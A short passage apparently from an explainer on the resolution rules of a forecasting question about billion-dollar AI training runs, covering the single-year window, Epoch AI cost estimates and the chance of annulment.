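Because the question covers a single year, an unnoticed billion-dollar run in 2026 can't spoil it, as an earlier model could under RAND's rules. The extra year gives researchers time to produce estimates. The last rule prevents missing cost information from counting as a no. Otherwise, the question would reward people for predicting secrecy rather than cost. But the rule also makes annulment quite likely. Epoch AI has published no training cost for any model newer than Grok 4, so if disclosure doesn't improve, the question could only resolve to yes or be annulled.
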